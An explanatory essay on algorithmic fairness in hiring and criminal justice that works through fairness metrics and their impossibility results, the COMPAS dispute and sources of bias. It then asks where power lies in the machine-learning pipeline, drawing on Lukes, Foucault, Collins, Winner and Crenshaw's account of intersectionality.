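# Power in the machine-learning pipeline and the limits of fairness research

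## The machine-learning pipeline and the usual tests of fairness

In machine learning, a computer fits a statistical model to past cases and then applies it to new ones. Banks use such models when deciding on loans, courts use them to estimate which defendants will reoffend, and employers use them to sort job applications. Fairness research grew out of the worry that these models treat some groups of people worse than others. Researchers in the field look for the fault mainly in the data, the model and its outputs, and have developed many measurements and remedies. Critics, many of them from critical theory (social theory that aims to explain domination in order to help end it), argue that the field pays too little attention to power, that is, to who decides that a model should exist, what it should predict, and what happens to the people it scores.

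Much of the disagreement is about the pipeline, the steps by which people make and use a machine-learning system, from choosing the problem through data, training and testing to deployment. Hiring is a convenient example because every step is easy to picture and researchers have studied a real case closely.

### An employer's filter, from problem to use

Suppose an employer receives more applications than its staff can read and wants a model to pick out the promising ones. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. The vendor in the study, pymetrics, handled an average of 2,404 applications per position.

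Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, start the pipeline before data collection, by asking whether a model would improve on the present way of deciding and whether the organisation has the data, money and skill to build one. The organisation then turns its aim into a prediction task that a computer can work on, a step known as problem formulation. For example, the aim "find good employees" might become the task "estimate from an application whether a supervisor would rate this person highly after a year".

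Next the employer needs past cases. Each has features, meaning the facts available when someone applies, and a label, the answer the model should reproduce. At pymetrics, the features come from sixteen online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The vendor labels at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. So a high score means, roughly, that an applicant plays the games like the people who already hold the job.

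Other employers use supervisors' ratings or how long people stayed. Whatever they use becomes the target variable, the quantity that developers train the model to predict. It is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity that matters, and who has the authority to choose it is a separate question. Ratings are a doubtful proxy for good work. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) collects evidence that stereotypes about competence can pull down the ratings of women and Black employees, and that minority staff may lose out where a personal relationship with a manager helps a career. Cleaning the data also involves choices that seem clerical but can affect fairness. Black and colleagues cite work in which dropping people with missing entries, instead of filling the gaps, made a sizeable difference to how a model treated different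 groups.

In training, a program adjusts the model until its predictions come as close as possible to the labels. Developers define closeness with an objective function, the quantity they build the system to maximize or minimize. They then test the model on cases they kept out of training.

In deployment, an organisation uses the finished model to make or guide real decisions. The pymetrics models give each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score under 0.5 means "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications received that verdict. Bommasani and colleagues treat it as a rejection, since no hiring manager can go through thousands of applications by hand. Ratings of the people the employer hires, and records of which of them stayed, later become data for the next model.

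### Three places to intervene

When a model treats groups unequally, developers can change its training data, its training process or its outputs. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts 341 publications on such remedies into these three categories, counting some more than once.

- **Pre-processing** (123 publications) alters the training data. One popular method, "massaging", changes the labels of cases that lie close to the line between acceptance and rejection.
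- **In-processing** (212 publications) alters the training, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal treatment to the objective function.
- **Post-processing** (56 publications) leaves the model alone and alters what happens to its scores. An employer might pass one group at 0.5 and another at 0.45.

In-processing is popular, but Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they were able to test. They ran thousands of model evaluations on several datasets. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, give a theoretical reason to expect something similar. They prove that, for a wide range of group measures, the best available trade-offs between fairness and the decision-maker's own goals are rules with a separate threshold for each group, whichever of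 the three routes the developers took. In one of their examples, an in-processing method produced such thresholds without access to the group attribute.

The law may nonetheless treat the routes differently. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of a lending model at the US firm Upstart. The investigators did not use the fairness literature's techniques, apparently because many of these techniques use attributes such as race to change a model's behaviour. Instead, they searched through combinations of input features, which took so long that Upstart had updated its model before they finished.

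Changing the data can also hide a gap between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until both groups contained the same share of successful cases. The groups then seemed to fare alike on the traditional measures, but a gap of about 10% remained on data from audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a trait such as race.

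### Counting the mistakes

A fairness metric is a statistical comparison of how a model treats different groups. Most of the common metrics are calculated from a single table that sorts applicants by what the model predicted and what was true.

| | Model recommends | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicant | True positive | Miss |
| Unsuitable applicant | False positive | True negative |

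*Equal selection rates*, also called demographic or statistical parity, requires that the model recommend the same share of each group's applicants. This share is the group's true and false positives divided by all its applicants. *Equal false positive rates* requires that the model recommend the same share of each group's unsuitable applicants. *Predictive parity* requires equal precision, which is the share of recommended applicants who are suitable, or true positives divided by true and false positives. A fourth quantity, the miss rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the model rejects.

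These metrics matter to different people. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, associate error rates with the people being judged, who can ask for the same treatment as others with the same actual outcome. Precision suits the decision-maker, who knows the score when deciding and learns the outcome later, if at all. In hiring, an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done and so cannot fill in the right-hand column of the table. Selection rates avoid this problem because they require no record of outcomes.

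They are also the basis of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law. Under this rule, a group's selection rate raises concern if it is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Pooled across all positions, pymetrics's models passed, recommending 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues applied the rule to the same decisions job by job, as US guidelines do, 10.62% of positions showed an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

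### Why the metrics conflict

Simple arithmetic can prevent all of these equalities from holding at once. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 suitable people in group A and 20 in group B, and a filter makes the following decisions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 16 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False positives | 10 | 4 |
| True negatives | 40 | 76 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
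| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

Recommendations are equally reliable in both groups, and suitable applicants from either group are equally likely to be recommended. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be recommended as one from group B, and the selection rates fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin.

The filter has no hidden flaw that would explain this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the relation as an identity, in which the base rate is the share of suitable people in a group:

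false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

With precision at 80% and the miss rate at 20%, the product of the last two factors is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in both groups. The first factor is 1 for group A, where half the applicants are suitable, and 0.25 for group B. The false positive rate is therefore 20% for group A and 5% for group B. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must also differ.

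Each repair makes something else worse. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its precision at 80% means recommending so few people that its miss rate rises to 80%. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% while recommending the same 16 suitable people cuts its precision to 50%. If the employer recommends 50 people from each group, at least 30 of those from group B will have been labelled unsuitable. If the labels came from biased ratings, the difference in base rates may be partly measurement error.

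Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Their first condition is calibration, which means that in each group, about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out to be suitable. The second is that suitable people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same is true of unsuitable people. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases nearly does. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, including scoring by a panel of human recruiters.

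Later work has mostly extended the result. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) moves from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist of them, and recovers the earlier theorems as the checklist grows. It also shows that, where base rates differ, removing all information about group membership from the features, both overall and within each outcome class, makes them useless for predicting the outcome. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that the conflict can partly be avoided if base rates can change, as they may when people respond to a filter by, for example, acquiring the skills it rewards. Equal error rates and equal precision can then hold together. But where meeting the standard is systematically harder for one group, this works only if there is another inequality between the groups, in the stakes of passing or failing.

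### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became central to the field through a dispute about criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial score, developed by a company then called Northpointe, that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from Broward County, Florida, where the authorities used them mainly in deciding whom to release before trial, and matched them with later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports error rates for 7,214 defendants. Among those not arrested again within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. A false positive, which would benefit a job applicant, can here count towards keeping a defendant in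 jail.

Northpointe answered that the score was equally precise for Black and white defendants, and ProPublica's own figures nearly support this, at 63% and 59% respectively. Both sides had described the same table correctly. Chouldechova pointed out that the recorded base rates were 51% and 39%, so a score with equal precision had to have unequal error rates. The imbalance remained when she raised the cut-off. According to Mitchell and colleagues, much of the later discussion tried to reconcile the two definitions or declare one of them right.

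Neither side noticed at first that a processing error in the data had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies the error. Correcting it changes the figures for precision but has little effect on the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. By then, researchers were also using the dataset to test methods of bias mitigation. Hort and colleagues found it in 51% of the publications that ran such experiments, and 45% of those publications reported only one fairness metric, which is too few to reveal a conflict of this sort.

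### Where researchers look for the cause

A gap in a metric can have many causes, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate this with two imagined colleagues. A medical researcher's model misses more heart attacks in women than in men because its training data include too few women, and it improves when she adds records of female patients. Her co-worker's résumé filter marks women down, and adding many more women's résumés changes nothing, because the labels are human ratings that already disfavour women and more ratings of the same kind cannot correct that.

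Their list of seven sources of harm has become a standard guide to where to look. The examples below apply it to the employer's filter.

| Source | Where it arises | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | In the world, even if the data describe it accurately | Past managers were mostly men |
| Representation bias | In the choice and sampling of cases | The data contain few older applicants |
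| Measurement bias | In features and labels used as proxies | Supervisors rate equal work unequally |
| Aggregation bias | In using one model for groups that differ | A career break means different things in different lives |
| Learning bias | In the objective function and other modelling choices | Overall accuracy improves at a small group's expense |
| Evaluation bias | In the test data and the measures reported | The test set contains few disabled applicants |
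| Deployment bias | In a mismatch between intended and actual use | Managers use a screening score to set pay |

In Suresh and Guttag's framework, COMPAS is a case of measurement bias because it uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more recorded offences there. Adjusting thresholds does not correct those records. Suresh and Guttag recommend more careful measurement for this type of problem and reserve extra data collection for representation bias. They find deployment bias hard to treat at all, because institutions and human decision-makers largely determine how a model's scores are used.

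Fairness researchers have studied some parts of the pipeline more than others. Black and colleagues reviewed about 1,000 fairness papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found about 300 that dealt with a specific part of the pipeline. The largest share of these concerned statistical modelling, especially ways of correcting a model. Far fewer concerned the decision whether to build a model, the formulation of the problem, or what happens after deployment.

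## What power means, and what it is to locate it

Fairness researchers pay the least attention to the steps where someone decides on behalf of other people, which is why critics say they neglect power. But "power" has several meanings in social theory, and who has power over a job applicant depends on which meaning we use.

### Power to and power over

In its widest sense, power is the ability to bring about an effect, such as an employer's ability to sort thousands of applications with a filter instead of reading them. Theorists call this "power to". It includes what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called power, which is people's ability to act together. In her sense, applicants who jointly refused to play a vendor's games would have power even if none of them had any alone. "Power over" is a relation between people, such as an employer's ability to turn an applicant away. The political theorist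 Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (second edition, 2005), objects that accounts built only on "power to" leave out conflict, and therefore how some people get others to comply.

Lukes at first held that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. He later called this a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never need to use, and because people can also use their power over others to benefit them. He now prefers to define power as agents' ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering their own interests or by affecting other people's, for better or worse. On this definition, an employer has power over the applicants it hires as well as those it rejects.

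### Winning decisions, setting the agenda, shaping wants

Lukes is best known for sorting theories of power into three "dimensions". The one-dimensional view measures power by who wins when people openly disagree. The political scientist Robert Dahl, its leading proponent, studied decisions in New Haven and recorded whose proposals succeeded, whose were turned down and who vetoed those of others. Different people prevailed on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

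A researcher could study the employer's filter in the same way. At pymetrics's average rates, a model would remove about 1,000 applicants for a position and leave about 1,400 for the employer to choose from. Suppose recruiters ask to interview 100 of the people the model removed, and the head of hiring allows five. In that case the head of hiring has a good deal of power over screening, and the recruiters have little. The applicants hardly appear in such a study because they take no part in the decisions.

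Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied to Dahl that people also exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up. Lukes calls this the two-dimensional view. By the time a recruiter and a manager argue about 100 applications, someone has already decided that a model will screen applicants and that the standard is resemblance to current staff. An applicant who thinks one of the games puts her at a disadvantage may find that it is no one's job to hear her complaint. On this view, power lies with the managers who chose automated screening and with the vendor, whose product determines what employers can ask for.

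Lukes adds a third dimension, in which the powerful influence what people want, so that no grievance forms. Applicants may come to see a low score as proof that they are unsuited to a kind of work and stop applying for it. There would then be no conflict to observe or complaint to suppress. The holders of this kind of power are also harder to identify, but they might include vendors that advertise their tests as objective and schools that have taught people to accept test results.

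Lukes admits that the evidence that power produces this kind of contentment can only be indirect, and suggests looking at what people do when a way out appears. Many members of India's lowest castes, whom some observers took to accept the caste system, converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which offered hope of escaping caste discrimination. An employer could offer applicants a choice between the games and an interview with a person. If many chose the interview, that would be some evidence that they were not content with the games, though they might simply expect better odds in an interview.

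### Norms, files and the examination

The historian and philosopher Michel Foucault was more interested in how institutions make people knowable than in who prevails over whom. In *Discipline and punish* (1977), he describes how eighteenth-century schools, hospitals and armies came to rely on the examination. At the French École Militaire, "good" pupils wore epaulettes of red silk and silver, "bad" pupils wore brown wool ones, and pupils moved up or down according to reports on their conduct. Such an examination compares each person with a norm and records how far they are from it. Institutions can also use the records to calculate averages and set new norms. Foucault includes the hiring of labour among the practices that adopted this method.

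The pymetrics filter fits this description closely. Current employees supply the norm, and the employer uses the score to see how close an applicant comes to it. Foucault also observed that those who hold disciplinary power stay out of sight while their subjects must be visible. Applicants reveal how quickly they think and how readily they take risks, but may learn little about how the vendor turns this into a score.

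Here power belongs mainly to the vendor and the psychologists behind its games, who define the norm and keep the files. The current employees have an odd part in it, since the way they play sets a standard for strangers even though they haven't chosen anyone.

In a later essay, *The Subject and Power* (1983), Foucault defines the exercise of power as action upon the actions of others. It shapes what they might do, so they must have some freedom. Foucault therefore does not count physically constraining a man in chains as a power relation. Applicants are free in this sense, and they respond to filters by practising the games or applying elsewhere. Foucault also holds that power exists only when someone puts it into action, whereas Lukes treats it as a capacity. They would therefore disagree about whether a manager who is entitled to overrule the model but never does so has power. Lukes's view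 is more useful for finding out who could have changed a result. Foucault's account also makes it difficult to tell which exercises of power are wrong, and the philosopher Nancy Fraser criticised him for this.

### Four domains

In *The Difference That Power Makes*, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (2017) offers a framework for studying power in four domains of social life at once. She developed it in her work on how racism, sexism and other systems of oppression combine. The table applies the framework to the filter.

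| Domain | What it covers | Example in hiring | Who has power there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Laws and large institutions | Applicants need wages, and most employers screen by algorithm | Legislators, large employers |
| Disciplinary | Rules and routines for managing people | A score under 0.5 ends an application | The employer's managers, the vendor |
| Cultural | Ideas that make an arrangement seem right | The belief that games measure merit | Vendors, schools, the media |
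| Interpersonal | Everyday dealings between individuals | A recruiter decides whether to reopen a file | The recruiter |

The same person can have power in one domain and little in another. A recruiter may be able to rescue a single applicant but have no say over the cut-off, and may have gone through the same games to get the job.

The structural row raises a difficulty because Lukes holds that power belongs to agents who could have acted differently. Someone with rent to pay cannot refuse a screen that nearly every employer uses, but the labour market is not an agent, so Lukes would not accept without qualification that it has power over applicants. Employers are agents, and for a group Lukes requires only that its members could have organised to act otherwise. So we should ask whether employers could together have adopted a better way of screening. If they could not, Lukes would speak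 of structural determination rather than power.

### What "where does power sit?" can mean

These accounts differ partly because "where does power sit?" combines three questions: at which point a change would alter the outcome, who can make that change, and what keeps them in that position.

An applicant who scores 0.47 would be recommended if the cut-off were lowered to 0.45, and might be if a different set of model employees were used or one game were removed. A developer can learn this by rerunning the model, but won't learn who can make these changes. The recruiter may see only whether the applicant was recommended. The employer's contract may let the vendor set the cut-off, and the vendor may be unwilling to redesign its games for one client when it sells the same set to others.

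If the vendor controls the cut-off, we still need to explain why it does and why that does not change. The vendor owns the software and has a database that a rival would need years to match. The employer has a legal right to choose its staff, and plenty of applicants who need the work. One way to examine this is to imagine replacing the head of hiring. If any successor would face the same costs and make the same choice, the replacement would achieve little. Critical theorists use the term structural injustice for unjust disadvantage that arises in this way, from many people acting within accepted rules.

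Much fairness research concerns only the point at which a change would alter the outcome. Suresh and Guttag's list of seven sources of harm is a good guide to finding that point. If supervisors' ratings disfavour women, a researcher using the list would correctly look at the labels. The list does not cover who chose the ratings or why the company would not pay for a better measure. This can matter in practice, as it did for the investigators of Upstart's lending model, who could look for a fairer version but did not control the model.

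Even the technical question is harder than it looks, because an outcome can have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the filter rejects an applicant whom a prejudiced recruiter would have rejected anyway. Removing the filter or replacing the recruiter alone would not help her, so an analyst who changes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Lukes still treats such cases as exercises of power, because either cause was enough to produce the result, but he distinguishes them from cases where one party's action made the difference.

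### Can a system exert power?

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, a review of fairness papers, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) object to fairness researchers' common claim that a system harms people or has power over them. They call the idea that a system itself exerts power "technodeterministic" because it makes systems responsible for inequality rather than the people who created them. They want researchers to discuss human choices, including the choices researchers themselves make. One exception they praise is an article by Kasy and Abebe, who ask who gets to pick an algorithm's objective function.

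Ovalle and colleagues use the word in an unusual way, to make a complaint about responsibility. Technological determinism is normally a theory about history, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change. A determinist might think that automated screening was bound to arrive and will transform hiring whatever employers and governments do. Someone can reject that theory and still write "the model rejected her", or accept it and still name every engineer who worked on the model. In both uses, though, the technology appears to leave no one with a choice.

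Lukes and Foucault both support the charge if it is read as a complaint about responsibility. Foucault writes that to speak of mechanisms of power is to suppose that "certain persons exercise power over others". For Lukes, we locate power in order to hold responsible the agents who could have acted differently. They need not have intended the result, or even known about it, so long as they could have found out. He gives the example of a drug company that exercises power over the public by selling a dangerous drug without checking it. Cigarette companies, in his view, did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. A vendor whose model disadvantages Black applicants for some jobs is like the drug company if it has the records to check each job but doesn't.

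The charge is weaker as an objection to the wording. Ovalle and colleagues themselves attribute harms to "power enacted by our systems", and say that they do not reject such approaches. "The model rejected her" is convenient shorthand, and it is harmful only when the analysis stops there. A system's creators are also not always the right people to name. The engineers who trained a hiring model may have had no say over its purpose, while the employer who bought it can stop using it at any time without ever having seen the code.

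*Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, gives a reason to examine the artefact itself. Winner rejected both technological determinism and the opposite idea that only the society around a technology matters. He argued that the design of a thing can settle a dispute in a community, and that some technologies require, or strongly favour, a particular political order. The atomic bomb, for instance, needs a strict chain of command.

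Winner's most famous example of the first claim is a set of low bridges on Long Island. In his telling, the planner Robert Moses had them built so that buses could not pass, which kept poor and Black people away from a public beach. Orange Pill Wiki's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* recounts that Bernard Joerges argued in 1999 that the restrictions on public transport were more complex than Winner had claimed. Critics of the second claim think Winner underestimated how many arrangements can go with the same technology.

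His general point does not depend on the bridges. A low bridge stops buses long after its planner has died, without anyone having to renew the decision. Similarly, a hiring filter can keep scoring applicants after its developers have moved to other firms and the manager who bought it has retired, using a cut-off that no one now at the company remembers choosing. An account that named only the people who made those decisions would not explain how the arrangement lasts.

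Such a causal role may amount to power in the sense of "power to", as when people speak of an engine's horsepower, but it should not count as "power over". Foucault separates the capacity to act on things from power, which is a relation between people, and he treats technology as one of the means by which people exercise power. A filter has no interests to further and cannot answer for what it does, but it can greatly extend the reach of whoever can alter or withdraw it. If nobody could alter or withdraw it any longer, it would still do harm, but its makers would be responsible only for their past actions, and no one would now hold power through it.

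### Whether so wide a concept explains anything

Some critics of fairness research define power very broadly. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) defines it as the ability to coerce, oblige, influence or command how other people's lives go, and adds that it can also spread through established ways of knowing and governing. This definition seems to exclude little, if anything, in hiring.

The sociologist Bruno Latour, whom Lukes quotes, called power a "pliable and empty term" and suggested abandoning it. On this view, a ruler's power consists of other people's obedience, so we need to explain why they obey. Saying that employers get their way because they have power explains nothing, just as Molière's doctor explains nothing when he says opium puts people to sleep by its "dormitive power". Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, worried about claims of hidden power. Infinitely many things fail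 to happen in any town, and an outside observer who chooses which of them matter will tend to find what he expected.

Lukes answers that anyone who alleges an exercise of power must give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and must identify how someone prevented this. His model is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution, which compares East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring cities in Indiana that had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against pollution in 1949, but Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, did not do so until 1962.

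US Steel rarely intervened in the debate. According to one campaigner, its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing. Crenson argued that the company's reputation was enough to keep people in Gary from raising the issue, because they anticipated its reaction. But Gary also had a strong party organisation and East Chicago did not, so Crenson went on to compare interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. He found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

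A claim of this kind can turn out to be false. Crenson would have had no case if Gary had acted as early as East Chicago, or if pollution had been as prominent an issue where industry seemed strong as elsewhere. Latour is right that "the employer has power" explains little by itself. The statement becomes informative when someone adds over whom, by what means and compared with what alternative. Even without that detail, it can help an applicant who wants a decision changed and needs to know who can change it.

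Hiring is a harder case than pollution. Lukes concedes that Crenson could easily assume a shared interest, since hardly anyone wants to be poisoned. Applicants don't share an interest in a filter, because those who score well gain from it. A study similar to Crenson's might compare employers that depend on a single vendor with similar employers that can choose among several, and check whether dependence makes employers slower to change a filter that applicants complain about.

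## Intersectionality, subgroup fairness and what a review of thirty papers found

Some fairness researchers approach power through intersectionality, the analysis of how systems of power such as racism and sexism work together to produce inequality. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) to describe a gap in American discrimination law. Computer scientists later turned part of her idea into a statistical test, and much of the criticism of their work concerns what they omitted.

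### Black women at General Motors

Crenshaw begins with a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. During a recession, the company laid people off by seniority, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority system carried the earlier discrimination forward.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal district court in Missouri ruled against the plaintiffs. It held that they could sue over race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The court saw no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women before 1964, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. They answered that this would defeat the purpose of their suit. The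 plaintiffs in the other case later won part of their claim, but it never dealt with the seniority system.

The court also worried that recognizing Black women as a protected class could lead to more and more new classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

In other cases, judges held that Black women were too different from other women, or from Black men, to represent them in court. Moore, a Black woman, complained of discrimination in promotions at Hughes Helicopters, where no Black woman held a job in the top five labour grades between 1976 and 1979. The court would not let her represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so she had to rely on figures for Black women alone. There were so few of them that promoting two would have brought their share of supervisors up to the expected level, and the court found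 no case to answer. In *Payne v. Travenol*, Black women proved extensive race discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant, but the court had not let them represent Black men and gave the men no share of the remedy.

Crenshaw admits that her argument can seem inconsistent, because it treats Black women as the same as other groups in one case and different in the next. She answers with the image that gave the theory its name. Traffic at an intersection comes from several directions, and a person there can be hit by a car from any of them, or by several at once. Similarly, Black women may face the discrimination that white women face, the kind that Black men face, both together, or a kind specific to Black women.

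She did not think courts could solve the problem by adding Black women to the list of protected groups. In her account, courts applying discrimination law consider whether race or sex interfered with an otherwise fair decision, and they leave the rest of the system unchanged. She pictures a basement in which disadvantaged people stand on one another's shoulders. Those at the top, who have only one disadvantage, can climb through a hatch in the ceiling by showing that they would already be upstairs "but for" that disadvantage. The ceiling stays in place, and people with several disadvantages remain below it because they cannot show this.

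### Equal by race and equal by gender

Subgroup fairness means equal scores on a fairness metric across combinations of attributes, such as race and gender together. Suppose an employer's filter screens 100 applicants from each of four groups and approves the following numbers.

| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Women | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
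| Total | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

An auditor who compares only Black with white applicants, or only men with women, finds equal approval rates. But the filter approves 30% of Black women and 50% of Black men. The rate for Black women is 60% of the rate for Black men, well below the four-fifths threshold in US guidelines.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites the best-known real example of such a gap, from a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial systems that analyse faces. The systems' error rates were as much as 34 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Comparing error rates separately by gender and by skin colour would not have revealed the size of the gap.

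The employer could correct the rates with a separate cut-off for each group, so that 40 people pass from each. Ten more Black women and ten more white men would pass, and ten fewer white women and ten fewer Black men would. That matters a great deal to those applicants, but it doesn't explain why the rates were unequal. The filter may have learned from current staff at a firm that had hardly ever hired a Black woman, or supervisors may have marked Black women down. White men also passed at 30%, possibly because the strongest white male candidates had better offers and never applied. Both groups have the same shortfall on the metric, but we would need to know the history of each to tell whether either was wronged, and whether in the same way.

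The same is true of General Motors. Equal layoff rates across the four groups would have saved some of the jobs the plaintiffs wanted back. But the corrected rates alone would not show that the company had once refused to hire Black women, and the seniority rule would have produced the same unequal layoffs in the next recession unless someone corrected the rates again.

### Too many groups, too few people

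The court's fear of permutation and combination turns out to be a real statistical problem. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, write the usual requirement as

|m(G) − m(all)| < ε, for every group G

Here m is a measure of the model's performance, such as its approval rate or accuracy, and ε is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. In the example above, the gap is zero for each race and each gender, but ten percentage points for each of the four combined groups.

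Combining n yes-or-no attributes produces 2ⁿ groups, so ten attributes produce 1,024. Himmelreich and colleagues give a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which produces 2,592 groups. Many of these would contain almost nobody. A model's accuracy for a group with one member is either 0% or 100%, and neither figure is very informative.

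Michael Kearns and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Black women are a quarter of the applicants in the example, so their gap of ten points counts as 2.5. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this sets the lowest standard for the smallest groups. If ε is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, even if the model is wrong about every member. The weighting also gives a developer a reason not to collect more data on a group that the model serves badly, since the test becomes stricter as the group's share of the data grows.

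One suggestion is to set a minimum level of performance for every group and test whether the model reaches it. For a minimum of m and a group of n people, the margin of error is 1.64 × √[m(1 − m) ÷ n]. Suppose the minimum is 70% accuracy and the data include 20 people from a group. If the auditor presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, the model passes with about 11 correct predictions out of 20. If the auditor presumes that it is unfair, the model needs about 17.

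The data cannot settle which presumption to use, because that depends on who should bear the risk of a mistake. In Moore's case against Hughes Helicopters, the court put the burden of proof on her and restricted her to figures for Black women. Crenshaw points out that this sample was so small that Moore could not have shown discrimination even if she had proved that qualified Black women were available. Whoever sets the burden of proof in an audit has power over its result, and the formula for subgroup fairness does not specify who that is.

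### Thirty papers and six tenets

Ovalle and colleagues set out to measure how much of intersectionality was retained when fairness research adopted it. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", found 75 relevant papers, and kept the 30 that had appeared in AI conferences, journals and books. Of these, 22 cited scholarship that treats intersectionality as a critical theory.

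The reviewers judged the thirty papers against six tenets from *Intersectionality*, a book by Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge, and wrote three or four guiding questions for each tenet. A paper counted as engaging with a tenet if it answered at least one of its questions, explicitly or implicitly.

| Tenet | One of the guiding questions, shortened | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Do the authors consider combined social categories? | 97% |
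| Social inequality | Do they ground the work in specific social or historical contexts? | 83% |
| Social justice | Do they aim to dismantle an injustice as well as document it? | 83% |
| Relationality | Do they discuss relationships between groups or structures? | 60% |
| Social context | Do they name their own social context? | 57% |
| Social power | Do they mention power? | 53% |

The questions explain much about the percentages. Any paper that compares Black women with other groups considers combined categories, so a score near 100% for complexity was almost certain. The test for power was also easy to pass, since a single mention was enough, yet 14 of the 30 papers failed it. Papers that did engage with a theme often did so only slightly. The share for relationality fell from 60% to 7% when Ovalle and colleagues counted only papers that answered three or more questions.

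The questions on social context concern the researchers' own position, such as the country they work in and how it affects their choices. A paper could therefore fail even if it described in detail the courts or employers that use a model. The history behind an inequality comes under a different tenet, which 83% of papers passed.

Of the papers that cited intersectionality scholarship, 64% engaged with power and 91% with social inequality, compared with 25% and 62% of the other eight. No paper on pre-processing engaged with power, social context or relationality, whereas half of those on in-processing engaged with power. Of the papers that described bias as purely statistical, 30% engaged with power. This would make sense if people who think of unfairness as a fault in the data have little reason to ask who collected the data or why.

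### How the papers used the idea

Ovalle and colleagues give examples of papers that they say reduce intersectionality to subgroup fairness. Carlos Mougán and colleagues combined each person's ethnicity and marital status into a variable called "EthnicMarital", and described this as a step towards intersectional fairness. James Foulds and Shimei Pan write in their abstract that intersectionality analyses "interlocking systems of power and oppression", but do not discuss power again. Another paper mentions power only in its related work section.

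Some papers got the history wrong. One says the discrimination in the General Motors case resulted from an effort to reduce race and gender bias separately. Crenshaw describes no such effort. The company had simply not hired Black women, and it was the court that treated race and gender separately.

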